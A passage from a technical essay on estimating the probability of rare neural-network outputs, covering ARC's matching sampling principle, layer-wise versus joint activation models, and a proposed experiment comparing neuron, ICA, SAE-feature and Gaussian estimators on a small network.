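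In that example, we already knew the structured part. Finding it in a trained network is harder, but the training history could help. Wu and colleagues use a random weight matrix whose singular values, which measure how much it stretches different inputs, go up to about 2.8. If training adds a pattern that connects one input direction to one output direction, the pattern doesn't clearly show up in the singular values unless its strength exceeds about 1.4. Someone who had kept the starting weights could subtract them to see what training changed, but would still have to decide which changes were useful and which were accidental.

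ARC gives a more general reason to use the training history. If a logical formula has 100 clauses, each true for 7/8 of all assignments to its variables, treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, that a random assignment makes them all true. That is a reasonable estimate for a randomly chosen formula. But if someone chose the formula so that every clause is true whenever a certain variable is true, the probability is at least 1/2. For a neural network, ARC hopes to start with an estimate that assumes the network is random, then update it during training with the same information that shapes the network.

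*ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) turns this hope into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation no longer than the network's list of weights. Given that explanation and enough time to run the network N times, an estimator should have a squared error no larger than that of an average over N random samples. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it derives its answer from the network's structure. If a mechanistic estimator checks a hundred inputs and gets the same output each time, it keeps its default for the unchecked inputs unless it has a structural reason to change it, whereas sampling would extrapolate from the hundred results.

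In the simplest version of the principle, the explanation could just state the answer. Eric prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring accurate estimates on average over random contexts. We could test a dictionary the same way. A good estimate for one output that its makers had in mind is weak evidence, but it is much harder to choose a dictionary that happens to work for hundreds of outputs selected later.

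Another version of the principle, "train and explain", adds a second algorithm that builds an explanation of the network as it trains. This might double the cost of training, which Eric considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The estimator may not be able to check the explanation. For example, training might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm could report this, but there might be no short proof of it. An estimator that accepts such reports is only as trustworthy as the process that produces them, so cherry-picking remains a risk if someone can tamper with the explanation.

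Wu and colleagues repeated the conjecture in 2026 and called it bold. It would imply, for instance, that an estimator could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The successes so far mostly concern random objects, such as the wide networks described earlier. For trained networks, Eric reports partial progress when there is one very wide hidden layer and only the second layer of weights is trained. Dropping high-order cumulants can fail there because training may make them larger than the low-order ones. ARC instead gives the estimator tables of numbers that describe the trained function, but was still working out how to use them efficiently.

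Even if the conjecture is true, it implies little about rare outputs. An estimator that always returned zero would beat N samples on every output whose probability is well below 1/N. Eric expects that a method that matches sampling on all networks would do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, including trained networks. Low probability estimation needs that improvement over sampling, but it isn't part of the conjecture.

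### Modelling all the layers together

All three approaches could still model one layer at a time, which ARC considers a mistake whichever variables the estimator uses. In ARC's earlier example of two layers that both calculate h(x), a layer-by-layer estimator treats the results as separate coin flips. An estimator that detected the repeated calculation could treat h(x) as a single coin flip that affects both layers, which gives the correct answer.

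For a feature model, this means giving each feature a direction in every layer but only one strength:

(x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾, …, x⁽ᴸ⁾) = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ⁽¹⁾, vⱼ⁽²⁾, …, vⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾)

where x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation vector at layer l. If the strengths aⱼ are independent, different features remain independent, but a single feature can make activations in distant layers rise and fall together. A product model over all the neurons in the network cannot do this, because it would treat even a neuron and its direct input as unrelated.

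However, a joint model can give some probability to activations that no input could produce. Each layer's activations follow from those of the layer before, so most combinations of feature strengths could never occur. Suppose the network contains 100 checks on its own calculations, and they always pass. If the joint model gives each check an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing, it will predict that at least one fails on about 10 per cent of inputs. If a failed check triggered an alarm, the estimate would bear little relation to the actual network's behaviour.

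The alternative is to allow only activations that some input could produce. The model then corresponds to a distribution over actual inputs, and its estimate is exact for that distribution. ARC uses an example to explain why this is also unsatisfactory. Suppose a function with N possible inputs is equally likely to return 0 everywhere or to return 1 for exactly one input, and it is too hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N). But a model built from real inputs can give a positive estimate only if it includes the input that returns 1, and the estimator has no practical way to find that input.

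ARC concludes that a good estimate may not correspond to any single probability distribution over activations. The estimator might track only summary quantities, such as averages of products, even if no distribution could have exactly those values. This objection applies to product models whether they assume independence between neurons or between features, but it doesn't provide a working replacement. Cumulant propagation already tracks such summaries, and it sometimes gives a negative average for a square, which is impossible.

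### A test that could separate the options

A useful test needs a network that is small enough to check exhaustively but has too few neurons to give each feature its own. For example, it could have 32 on-or-off inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and 40 outputs, each trained to detect a simple pattern such as two particular inputs both being on. Each input would be on with probability 0.1. There are 2³² possible input combinations, about 4.3 billion, so a single graphics processor could run them all. Weighting each combination by its probability would give exact answers instead of estimates from samples.

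The rare events would be outputs above high thresholds, with perhaps 200 thresholds chosen to have true probabilities between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁵. Researchers would compare five models of each layer's activations:

- independent neurons, each with its own fitted distribution
- independent whitened coordinates, with the rotation fixed in advance, because this product model depends on it even though QLD's estimate does not
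- independent coordinates along the directions found by independent component analysis, which are as close to independent as a linear change of coordinates allows
- independent SAE features, with a separate distribution for each strength and Gaussian noise for the reconstruction error
- a Gaussian with the full covariance matrix, which does not favour any linear coordinates

For each kind of model, the estimator would draw activations from its model of one layer, pass them through the next layer's weights and ReLUs, and fit the same kind of model to the results. The outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so the estimator could calculate their tails by convolution, or from the standard formula for the Gaussian model. Researchers should also run a one-step version that fits each model to the last layer's true activations. This would separate the error of the independence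 assumption from errors that build up over several layers.

Every method, including ordinary and importance sampling, should get the same total amount of computation, counting any used to train the dictionary. The score should depend on the ratio between the estimate and the truth, with estimates of zero raised to a fixed minimum. Wu and Hilton's experiments used a fitted adjustment, but this test should not, because the adjustment could hide a method whose estimates are consistently a thousand times too low.

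Independent inputs would favour the feature model, because the inputs themselves would be independent features. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with inputs that share a common cause, such as a hidden switch that raises every input's probability of being on from 0.1 to 0.5 in one case in a thousand. They could still calculate the exact answers by reweighting the 4.3 billion possible combinations of inputs.

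| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| SAE features beat neurons and independent components in both versions of the test | Learned features as the default |
| Neurons do about as well as SAE features, and both beat the Gaussian | Neurons, since the shape of each distribution matters more than the dependence between them |
| Independent components do about as well as SAE features | A change of linear coordinates, without a larger dictionary |
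| The Gaussian beats every product model | Tracking covariances instead of looking for independent variables |
| SAE features win the one-step version but lose over the whole network | Features combined with joint modelling of layers |
| Every product model fails once there is a common cause | Independence only as a default that arguments can correct |

Dictionary size could distort the comparison. A dictionary of 160 features in a 20-neuron layer contains 3,200 numbers for the directions alone, while a full covariance matrix has only 210 distinct entries. If the dictionary gave better estimates, the reason might be its extra parameters. Tracking the neurons' means, covariances and third-order cumulants takes 1,770 numbers, and adding the fourth order brings that to 10,625. Running both versions would show whether a neuron-based estimator with a similar number of parameters could do as well.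 Researchers should also try several dictionary sizes and report the results for all of them.

Reconstruction error could make good features look like a poor basis. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to capture may affect the output more than random noise of the same size would. To test this, researchers could run the feature model once with Gaussian noise in place of the error and once with real errors, each paired with the feature strengths from the same input. If the real errors made the estimates much better, part of the problem would be what the dictionary missed, not only dependence between its features.

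The hardest confound is that the training data may not contain the rare event. If researchers trained the dictionary on 65,536 random inputs, an output with probability 10⁻⁹ would have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of appearing. A poor estimate could then mean either that the features were dependent or that the dictionary's training data contained no examples of the relevant feature. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a second set of models on data that include many more of the rare inputs, weighted to restore the correct frequencies. All five models would need the same data, or the dictionary would have an unfair advantage. If only the dictionary improved, this would suggest that learned features are good variables but that the dictionary can't learn the ones that matter from ordinary training data.
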